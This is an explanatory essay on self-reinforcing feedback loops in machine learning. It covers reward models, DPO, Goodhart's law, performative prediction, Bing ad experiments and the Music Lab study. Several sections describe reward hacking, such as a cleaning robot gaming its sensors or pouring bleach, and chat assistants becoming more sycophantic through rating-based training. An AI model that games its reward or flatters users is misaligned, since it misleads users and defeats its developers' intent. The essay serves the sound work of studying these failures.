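# Self-reinforcing feedback loops in machine learning, from the 2016 warning to chat assistants trained on user ratings

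## Rewards, ratings and the 2016 list of ways they go wrong

A feedback loop in machine learning occurs when a system's outputs change the data, people or surroundings from which it later learns. For example, a video site recommends a clip, viewers click on it partly because the site recommended it, and the next version of the recommender learns from those clicks. Many such loops are harmless, and some correct their own errors. In a self-reinforcing loop, each cycle makes a small deviation bigger, so a lucky burst of early clicks can determine what the site recommends for a long time.

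*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, lists feedback loops among the ways a system can score well on its objective and still miss what its designers meant. It gives them one paragraph, with online advertising as the example. A company that trains a chat assistant on its users' ratings sets up a similar loop. Explaining where that loop might close requires some terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and error, guided by a score.

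### Policy, reward and proxy

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the basic terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The policy is the rule that picks an action, heater on or off, for each temperature. The reward is the number that training tries to raise, which here is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random. Over many attempts, training shifts the policy towards the actions that led to more reward.

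In a chat assistant, the language model is the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt and draws its reply from that distribution. Training makes some answers more likely and others less likely. Developers can't directly measure whether a piece of advice was good, so they base the reward on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as clicks for usefulness or a rater's preference for quality.

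Lambert points out that the standard set-up for language models also leaves out part of the thermostat example. The heater warms the room, so each action affects the temperature the thermostat measures next. A language model in training usually gets its prompts from a fixed collection, and its answer to one prompt has no effect on the next. This simplifies the mathematics, but it means the formula doesn't account for answers that change the person who reads them.

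### How developers train a chat assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a piece of calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an open model that had gone through the later stages of training, called post-training, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

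The classic recipe for post-training comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used their judgments to turn GPT-3, its pretrained model at the time, into InstructGPT. Paul Christiano and John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also worked on it. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote example answers and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts. In the second, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer. In the third, the fine-tuned model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning shifted the fine-tuned model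 towards answers that scored well. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The reward model turns comparisons into scores with a formula that goes by the name of Bradley–Terry. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

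When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A gap of one point gives the higher-scored answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it about 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until these predictions match the choices people made. Only the gap affects the prediction, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. The score also doesn't measure truth or benefit. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligns GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

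Reinforcement learning against such a model needs a brake, since the reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble those it learned from. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a reference policy, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

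Developers can repeat the second and third steps. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons of answers from the current best policy, training a new reward model on them, and then using it to train a new policy. In their own project, most comparisons came from the supervised models and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. When developers repeat these steps, the current model's answers determine what people can compare, and those comparisons shape the next model. Lambert reports that leading assistants in 2026 go through many rounds of training.

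Chat assistants also learn from more than one reward. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it scores ChatGPT's answers on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written guidelines for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The choice of rewards and their relative weights shape the assistant's behaviour. A developer can therefore change an assistant's manner by giving one reward more weight, without changing the rewards themselves.

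Some of these signals are harder to exploit than others. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer, and Lambert treats training on such verifiable rewards as a separate stage of modern post-training. Open-ended conversation has no such checker. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, puts the stage with a learned reward model last because a learned reward is so open to exploitation and drift. Running it last shortens the time that training spends optimizing against that reward.

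Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the need for a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known solution to the objective above. Under the ideal policy, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 7.4 times as likely when $\beta = 0.5$.

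Rafailov and colleagues turned that equation round. If the reward fixes the ideal policy, then the policy also reveals the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}.$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The resulting formula for people's preferences depends only on the two models' probabilities, so developers can train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each update raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, with larger updates where the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as standard reinforcement learning at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

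DPO does not train a separate reward model, but its policy still contains an implicit reward, learned from people's comparisons with all their quirks. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas reinforcement learning can use the model's own fresh answers, known as on-policy data. Rufus-Air's developers chose reinforcement learning for their learned-reward stage for this reason. According to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what a model trained on, developers now typically combine supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

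### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

All of these recipes optimise a proxy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how this is expected to happen in reinforcement learning. Optimising the proxy improves the true objective at first, but eventually the correlation between the two breaks, and further optimisation makes the true objective worse. The KL term above is there largely to stop training before that point.

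In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. Under their formal definition, a proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, no choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning both other rooms scores 0, although the owner values these options at 1 and 2.

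The test is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy passes only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any proxy for a chat assistant would fail, so failing the test is little guide to how bad the results will be in practice, and they concede that their conservative definition weakens the conclusion. They do cite an experiment in which hand-built proxies led to actual reward hacking in five of nine settings. For feedback loops, the more important feature of the definition is that both rewards stay fixed while the policy changes.

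### The six sources and the advertising example

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deals with accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and reward hacking is one of its five research problems. Much of the discussion follows an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Amodei and colleagues name six sources of reward hacking:

- Partially observed goals: the robot knows the office only through imperfect sensors, so a reward for seeing no mess also pays it for closing its eyes.
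- Complicated systems: the more complex the agent and the more strategies open to it, the likelier it is that some bug offers a way to cheat.
- Abstract rewards: a reward that refers to a concept may need a neural network to recognise the concept, and peculiar inputs can fool neural networks.
- Goodhart's law: bleach use tracks cleaning well enough until bleach use earns the reward, and then the robot may pour bleach down the drain.
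- Feedback loops: part of the objective reinforces itself.
- Environmental embedding: some physical sensor or chip has to compute the reward, and a capable enough agent could tamper with it, which researchers often call wireheading.

The entry on feedback loops describes an objective function with "a component that can reinforce itself", which grows until it "drowns out or severely distorts" what the designer wanted the objective to represent. The example is an ad-placement algorithm that shows more popular ads in larger type. Larger type brings an ad more clicks, which count as popularity, so the algorithm makes the type larger still. Ads that had one small, passing burst of popularity end up "rocketed to permanent dominance". The designer chose clicks to learn which ads people find most useful, but after enough rounds the clicks mostly reflect which ads the algorithm has been showing in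 large type.

The initial burst could be due to chance rather than the ad's merits, and could be long over by the time the ad dominates the page.

Amodei and colleagues first locate the trouble in the objective, then later in "the positive feedback inherent in the deployment strategy", which here means the rule about type size. The later description seems better, because the objective stayed the same while the display rule changed how many clicks a given ad was likely to get. Had the site shown every ad in the same size, clicks would have stayed a noisy but fairly unbiased measure.

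The entry closes by calling all this a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the correlation breaks because the objective has a self-amplifying component. That is fair as far as it goes, since a decent measure did stop working once the system acted on it. But the bleach and ad examples go wrong differently. A litre of bleach earns the robot the same reward on the first day as on the hundredth, and the damage comes from optimizing too hard for a fixed proxy, so easing off would help. With the ads, the algorithm's earlier choices affect its later measurements, so the loop doesn't require hard optimization and continues for as long as the site keeps its rule about type size.

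Amodei and colleagues were fairly relaxed about reward hacking in the systems of their day. Engineers could catch an ad system with an obviously broken loop in testing, or replace it if it performed poorly, and lose only some revenue for a while. Amodei and colleagues expected more serious trouble from more complicated reward functions and from agents that act over longer timescales, partly because an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". They also acknowledged that reward hacking in existing systems can go unnoticed inside a larger system. They suggested remedies such as capping the reward and training the reward function in advance, out of the agent's reach.

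Their reassurance about advertising depends a good deal on the word "obviously". A business that sells ads can see its revenue fall. Testing catches a broken loop only if it measures something the loop has not already pushed up, and it is less clear what that would be for a chat assistant. OpenAI describes its own pre-launch evaluations of ChatGPT as a proxy for how useful the model is to its users.

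## What makes a feedback loop self-reinforcing

If a chat assistant flatters its users a little more with every release, a feedback loop could be the cause, but so could two simpler processes. A developer who mistakes one cause for another may well fix the wrong thing.

### Three situations and one question

In one-shot proxy misspecification, a developer optimises a fixed, flawed reward once, and the system's outputs do not change the reward. The robot that pours bleach down the drain and reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it are both examples. A fixed reward can cause serious trouble without a loop. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that optimising one can make a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. An assistant could therefore become more flattering with each release simply because its developer optimised the same reward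 harder each time.

Re-anchoring means using the latest model, rather than a fixed one, as the reference for each training round. The KL penalty then limits how far the model moves in one round, but not in total. According to *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), training with a fixed reference always searches the neighbourhood of the original model, while updating the reference every round can let small moves add up and carry the model well away from it. This can happen even if the reward stays the same. In the ideal case, $k$ re-anchored rounds are equivalent to one round with the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ divided by $k$.

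Re-anchoring isn't a fault in itself. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resetting the reference improved results on a summarisation task, which they attribute to training reaching regions where the reward model is more accurate.

In a closed feedback loop, the system's outputs change its later rewards or training data. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of an ad system that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them even more popular.

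These situations differ in whether the system's outputs in one round affect the reward or data in the next. They do in the ads example, but not for the bleach robot or for a re-anchored model with a fixed reward, where only the starting point has moved.

With on-policy data, the test is whether earlier outputs change the score that a given answer receives or the examples that the model has to imitate. If a re-anchored model had come out differently last round, it would write different answers this round, so its training data would trivially differ. But a fixed reward model would still give any particular answer the same score.

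Retraining on fresh data doesn't by itself create a feedback loop. A weather service can retrain its model every night on the latest measurements, but its forecasts don't affect the rain. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) calls such a system an "open-loop system with memory" because its dataset grows independently of its decisions.

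Several of these can also happen at once. Collecting new comparisons of the current model's answers, as Ouyang and colleagues describe, closes a loop. Starting the next round from the current model adds re-anchoring, and the reward model may be flawed from the beginning.

### Loop gain

A closed loop can shrink a deviation as easily as enlarge it. The loop gain, $g$, is the factor by which a small deviation grows or shrinks in one trip round the loop. If $d_t$ is the deviation after $t$ rounds, then

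$$d_{t+1} = g\,d_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d_t = g^t d_0.$$

Suppose a site shows two equally useful ads, and one happens to get a lead of 1 percentage point in its share of clicks. The site then prints that ad in slightly larger type. If the larger type brings it a lead of 1.3 points in the next round, the gain is 1.3, and the lead grows to 1.7, 2.2 and so on, reaching about 13.8 points after ten rounds. If the larger type brings it a lead of only 0.7 points, the lead shrinks to about 0.03 points after ten rounds. The ads, the lucky start and the measure of success are the same in both cases. The cases differ in how strongly type size responds to clicks and how strongly clicks respond to type size. The gain is the product of these two effects, so weakening either one lowers it.

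A self-reinforcing loop is a closed loop whose gain is above 1 over some range. Below 1, luck dies out. A persistent cause does not, and the loop enlarges its effect. Suppose one ad really is more useful and would earn an extra lead of $s$ points each round whatever its type size. Then

$$d_{t+1} = g\,d_t + s,$$

and for gains between 0 and 1 the lead settles at $s/(1-g)$. An ad that deserves a lead of 1 point ends up with 3.3 points at a gain of 0.7, and with 10 points at a gain of 0.9. So the loop exaggerates a real difference up to a fixed limit, but it can't turn an accident into a lasting result. In that sense a closed loop with gain below 1 is harmless. A gain of 0.9 still deserves some attention, because any bias in the clicks ends up ten times as large.

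The gain is negative when the response overshoots. At $-0.7$, the deviation switches sides each round and fades. At $-1.3$, it switches sides and grows each round. This is a fault, but nothing takes over permanently the way the lucky ad does.

No real loop can sustain a gain of 1.3 for long, because a 1-point lead would exceed 100 percentage points by the eighteenth round, which is impossible. Long before that, the site has no room to make the ad's type any larger, and most of the people who might click have already done so. The gain therefore falls as the lead grows. A simple model is $d_{t+1} = 1.3\,d_t(1-d_t)$, where $d_t$ is the lead as a fraction. A 1-point lead then grows by nearly 30% a round at first, reaches about 9.5 points after ten rounds and levels off at about 23. The gain there is 0.7, so small disturbances die out.

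The ad with the lucky start still has a 23-point lead after the loop levels off. That lead came from chance, and the rival ad would have it if it had started with the same luck instead.

Pagan and colleagues make a related point from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback systems. Amplifying feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems. In nonlinear ones, limits such as saturation can stabilise the loop, an effect engineers use deliberately in some signal amplifiers. Damping feedback doesn't guarantee stability. Pagan and colleagues therefore focus more on whether the whole system converges, and to what, than on whether a loop is "positive" or "negative".

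They built a small simulation of a recommender to show the difference, with two versions that are both closed loops and both settle. In the first, about a thousand users belonged to two groups of nearly equal size, one of them much less interested in the item on offer. Users who got no recommendation left the platform, and each newcomer joined a group with a probability equal to that group's current share of users. After 10,000 steps the less interested group had fallen from 504 users to 89, and it stayed there. In the second, the recommender began by underestimating one group's interest, and the users' responses gradually corrected the error until it was close to zero.

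### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that change what they predict, and gives conditions under which the resulting feedback loops settle. In its main example, a bank estimates that a borrower has a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In their notation, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results once the bank, or anyone else, puts that model to use. A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a data point $z$. Retraining means finding the model that does best on the data which the previous model brought about:

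$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles on a single model, whatever the starting point, if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model. It caps how far the distribution moves for each unit of change in the parameters. The distance is the "earth mover's distance", roughly the effort of reshaping one heap of data into another.
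- $\gamma$ is the curvature of the loss (its strong convexity). A large $\gamma$ means a steep-sided bowl, in which the loss rises quickly as the model moves away from the best one.
- $\beta$ is the smoothness of the loss. It caps how quickly the slope of the loss, which determines where training moves the model, can change when the data or the parameters change. A small $\beta$ means a smooth loss.

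The proof follows one trip round the loop. Changing the deployed model by a distance of 1 moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the slope of the loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. Because the loss is bowl-shaped with curvature $\gamma$, its lowest point then moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. The loop gain is therefore at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which the condition requires to be below 1.

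Perdomo and colleagues imagine a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. With numbers chosen for illustration, suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the real chance by 3 points. A forecaster who learns from past tosses predicts 60%, which raises the real chance to 63%. The next forecasts are 63% and 63.9%, and they eventually settle at about 64.3%. This is the same recurrence as for the deserving ad, with a gain of 0.3.

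A forecast of 64.3% matches the outcomes, but a forecast of 75% has the smallest squared error. The 75% forecast is wrong, since the real chance is then only 67.5%, but it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The average squared error falls slightly, from 0.230 to 0.225. The first forecast is an example of what Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability, where retraining no longer changes the model, and the second of performative optimality, where the model has the lowest loss on the data it causes. Which is preferable depends on whether the forecaster should be influencing the coin at all, and mathematics can't settle that.

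Stable and optimal models can be far apart. Perdomo and colleagues show that they lie close together when the data barely react to the model and the loss is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes a constructed problem in which the only stable model is the worst available, when each model is judged on the data it causes. There, retraining converges to the worst model whenever $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ lies between a half and 1. A gain below 1 rules out runaway growth but doesn't ensure that retraining settles on a good model.

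When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes how a navigation app could cause a similar cycle. If it sends everyone leaving a concert down the quickest side road, that road jams and is no longer the quickest.

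Kehrenberg and colleagues use the traffic example to argue that performative prediction differs from Goodhart's law. A family that buys books because a school's model counts books in the home is gaming a measure, whereas the drivers only want to get home.

The condition has limits for judging real systems. Because $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is an upper bound on the gain, a loop may settle even when it exceeds 1; Perdomo and colleagues show only that the loop can then fail to settle. The theorem also requires a bowl-shaped loss, and *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes that without one, even very weak feedback can prevent convergence. The loss of a large neural network isn't bowl-shaped in its parameters, so the guarantee doesn't cover language models. The basic theory also assumes that the world reacts to each model as if it were the first. That assumption doesn't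 fit borrowers or users whose habits an earlier model has changed, and Kehrenberg and colleagues cover them in a separate "stateful" version of the theory.

### Four hard cases

Lambert's thermostat is in a closed loop because the heater changes the temperature that the thermostat measures next. If the room is 3 degrees too cold and the heater brings it to within 1 degree by the next reading, the gain is about a third, and the loop corrects errors. If an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, so that it heats a room that is already too warm, the loop becomes self-reinforcing until the heater reaches full power.

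The bank's prediction of default is self-fulfilling because it helps to cause the default, but one forecast about one loan isn't a loop. Pagan and colleagues point out that someone has to reuse the outcome, for example by retraining the model on it. Even then the loop may be weak. Suppose the model overestimates the risk of some customers by 10 points, and the higher interest rate raises their actual rate of default by 3 points. The next model overestimates by 3 points, the one after by 0.9, and the error fades. The loop is self-reinforcing only if an extra point of predicted risk causes more than a point of extra default. A forecast can therefore be largely self-fulfilling without being self-reinforcing, though people often use the two terms interchangeably.

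Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. If the help works, the prediction turns out wrong, as the district intended. A model carelessly retrained on these results could then classify such pupils as not at risk, and the district might withdraw the help that had worked.

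Suppose students sit an exam once, and the examiners reward long essays more than good ones. Students who pad their essays do well, and the marks stop reflecting ability. This is one-shot proxy misspecification, because nothing the students write changes the marking. If the same students sit the same exam every year and build on last year's habits, the padding may keep growing, but this is closer to re-anchoring than to a closed loop because the marking scheme stays the same.

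Suppose examiners rewrite a flawed exam's marking scheme each year from the previous year's top answers. This creates a feedback loop, because each year's essays determine how the next year's are marked. If last year's best essays ran 100 words longer than the subject needed, the new scheme treats that length as the standard, and this year's best students write 130 words too many to stand out. The excess has grown by a factor of 1.3, which is the loop's gain, and the essays will keep growing until the students run out of time. If the examiners check the top answers against the syllabus and cut the padding in half before writing the new scheme, the excess falls to 65 words and the gain to 0.65. The loop still exists, but the padding now shrinks each year.

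The two exams could look much alike after one year, when the results show only that padded essays score well. Identifying the kind of problem requires a second round of results and some knowledge of how the examiners wrote the marking scheme.

### Whether every deployed system is in a loop

A sceptic might object that if nearly every deployed model is in a feedback loop, it is uninformative to say that a chat assistant or an ad site is in one. Once people use a model, it changes something, and developers nearly always retrain it on data that reflect the change. Perdomo and colleagues call performativity "ubiquitous" and mention traffic, policing, recommendations and share prices. Pagan and colleagues find five places where a decision can feed back into a learning system, and several can operate at once.

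The warning about ads depends on the gain, which is how much a difference between ads is multiplied from one round to the next. If the gain is above 1, a small random difference will be larger a round later. An ad site could test this by choosing some ads at random, giving each a boost of 1 point, and measuring how much of the boost is left in the next round. If 0.7 points remain, the site has a feedback loop but little reason to fear it, because the gain is below 1 and the difference is shrinking.

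*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a closed loop that mostly corrected itself. The experiment put a small language model through four rounds of the cycle that Ouyang and colleagues describe, with fresh preferences and a new reward model each time. The loop was clearly closed, since different answers would have produced different preference data. The gap between the learned reward and the one it was meant to imitate tended to shrink over the rounds, because each new reward model was trained on answers that exploited the last one. A little overoptimisation remained at the end. Early mistakes often persisted when training continued from earlier trained policies instead of restarting from the original one.

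An important limit of this result is that Wolf and colleagues used a larger, fixed reward model in place of human raters. The trained model's answers could affect which comparisons the reward model was given, but not how it scored them. People who use an assistant every day may come to like what it gives them, and the experiment does not include that effect.

A loop can also have different gains for different deviations. An assistant trained on its users' ratings might correct its spelling mistakes from round to round while amplifying its flattery, so a claim that a system is self-reinforcing should specify the deviation. The sceptic's objection does hold against anyone who calls a loop self-reinforcing just because it ended badly. Showing that a loop is self-reinforcing requires evidence that a particular deviation grew because of the system's own earlier outputs. Otherwise, re-anchoring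 or a single badly chosen reward could explain the result just as well.

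## Feedback loops in production systems before 2016

The feedback loop in advertising was already a familiar problem in 2016. Amodei and colleagues mention earlier research on feedback loops in machine learning, "particularly ad placement", and cite a paper about ads on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, for the type-size example. Engineers at Google had also published warnings by then.

### Direct and hidden loops at Google

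The workshop paper *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014) lists hidden feedback loops among the risks of running machine learning systems. Programmers use "technical debt" as a metaphor for the extra work later caused by shortcuts that get a product out quickly. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) explain the loops in more detail in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They say such loops make it hard to predict, before releasing a model, what it will do.

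In a direct feedback loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. An ad system that learns from clicks, for example, gets data only about the ads it displayed. Sculley and colleagues say the theoretically correct remedy is a bandit algorithm, which sometimes tries options that currently look worse in order to learn about them. Most teams use ordinary supervised learning instead, partly because bandit algorithms may not cope with the huge number of options in a real product. Simpler measures are to randomise some of the choices or to prevent the model from influencing part of the data.

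In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. If the first improves, users click differently on the reviews, and the second learns from those clicks. The two systems can belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues imagine two investment firms with separate stock-market models, where an improvement or a bug in one model changes how the other firm trades.

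Hidden loops are hard to test because each team measures only part of the loop. Suppose a 1-point change in the product system's choices causes a 0.8-point change in the review system's choices, and a 1-point change in the review system's choices causes a 1.5-point change in the product system's. The gain around the loop is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, which is above 1, so the loop is self-reinforcing. But a team that tests its own system while the other stays frozen measures only one of the two effects.

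Sometimes nobody knows that two systems are connected. One team writes its predictions to a log, and another team starts using the log as an input. Sculley and colleagues call the second system an undeclared consumer, and say such consumers are difficult to detect unless the first team restricts access. If the second system's output then affects the first system's data, the two systems form a feedback loop.

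They also say that loops are harder to notice when they work gradually, as they may when developers seldom update a model. In the ad example, a lucky 1-point lead grew by a factor of 1.3 each round. If the site retrains its model every night, the lead reaches about 14 points in ten days, and someone will probably ask why the ad is so far ahead. If it retrains every three months, the lead is only 2.9 points after a year. By then the site has new users, new advertisers and perhaps a new design, any of which could explain a change of 2 points. A two-week test before launch would end before the first retraining.

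Sculley and colleagues give no measurements for any of this. Their paper is good evidence that experienced engineers worried about such loops, but it doesn't show how often the gain exceeds 1.

### How Bing's ads shaped their own data

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a working ad system in much more detail. Advertisers bid on search terms. When someone searches, a model estimates the chance that each eligible ad would be clicked in each position on the page. The system multiplies that chance by the bid and picks the layout with the highest total, leaving out ads that score below a minimum called the reserve. Ads in the main column are more noticeable than those in the sidebar, so position matters here as type size does in the 2016 example.

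The model's estimates therefore affect which ads get clicks and what advertisers pay. Over time, people who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore them or switch to another search engine. Advertisers also adjust their bids based on their returns, which creates a hidden loop if their own software sets the bids. The ads shown also determine the next model's training data.

Suppose two ads with equal bids would each get clicks from 5% of users in the top position, but the model estimates 5% for one and 3% for the other. The first ad always wins the position, and its clicks confirm the estimate. The second never appears there, so the model gets no new training data to correct the 3%. If the model had estimated 7% for the second ad, the ad would have won the position, and its lower click rate would have brought the estimate down. Overestimates therefore tend to get corrected, while underestimates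 can last. In this simple case the underestimate has a gain of exactly 1, since it neither grows nor shrinks. Real models also learn from similar ads, which should soften the effect.

Even the clicks that the system records can be misleading. Bottou and colleagues used pages from three hours of Bing traffic to test whether a strong ad at the top helps or hurts the ad below it. They compared 2,000 pages where the top ad had a low estimated click probability with 2,000 where the probability was high. The table gives the share of pages on which users clicked the second ad.

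| Estimated chance of a click on the top ad | All pages | Second ad rated low | Second ad rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, users clicked the second ad more often when the top ad was strong. When Bottou and colleagues split the pages by the second ad's own rating, users in both groups clicked it less often below a strong top ad. The most likely explanation is that users wanted different things. Someone who searches for "car insurance" is more likely to click on any ad than someone who searches for "common cause principle", and the model rates ads higher on the first kind of search. The comparison over all pages therefore mixes the effect of the top ad with the difference between the searches.

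The percentages come from few clicks (only 32 for the 18.1%), and chance could account for all three gaps. The table is better evidence that logs can be confusing than of how ads affect each other. Bottou and colleagues warn that some factor they hadn't considered could reverse the result again. They add that a more accurate click model could lose money, because it would rate second ads lower on commercial searches and push some into the sidebar.

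To solve this, they deliberately added randomness. For five weeks, they multiplied the main column's reserves by a random number on part of Bing's traffic, collecting data from 22 million pages. After correcting for how likely each outcome had been, they estimated the effect of lowering the reserves by 18%, and a live test closely matched the estimate.

This estimate leaves out the slower loops, though. Bing randomised individual page views without regard to who was searching, so one person could see both versions. If too many ads annoyed that person, the effect would show up in both groups. Bottou and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users and advertisers don't react, and say this assumption needs constant checking because it is easy to raise revenue at the expense of both. Tests that assign each user to one version, usually for a couple of months, capture more of the reaction. But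 each auction involves several advertisers, and controlling for users and advertisers at once is "probably impossible". Amodei and colleagues' confidence that testing would catch a broken ad loop therefore seems a little optimistic, at least for loops that involve advertisers.

### Music Lab: the same songs in eight worlds

A company can't rerun its own history to see whether another ad would have won with different luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did something close to this with songs. Their website, Music Lab, listed songs with their download counts and had no learning algorithm, so it tested popularity feedback in isolation.

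The site offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Across two experiments, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could play, rate and download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. In each experiment, about 700 people entered each world and about 1,400 chose without seeing any counts.

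The first experiment showed the songs in random order. The second sorted them by downloads, most popular first, which is closer to printing popular ads in larger type. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that visitors had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song in the first experiment and almost a 50% chance in the second.

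Visible counts made success more unequal. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets equally many downloads and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all of them. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds in the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. It was 0.19 among visitors to the second experiment who saw no counts.

Success also became harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues found that a song's share of downloads differed more between the eight worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. The songs and starting counts were identical and the visitors were similar, so knowing more about the songs could not have removed these differences. Quality still mattered. Songs that did best without visible counts rarely did badly in these worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was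 possible.

The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within them. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with sorted songs, but Salganik and Watts report that the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p \approx 0.06$). The audience had also changed, from 36% female to 74%. In a third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older participants and sorted songs, inequality was similar but unpredictability seemed lower. Salganik and Watts suspect this is because these participants played about twice as many songs, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

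A later Music Lab study, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the effect of popularity more directly. It inverted the songs' displayed popularity on a site with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

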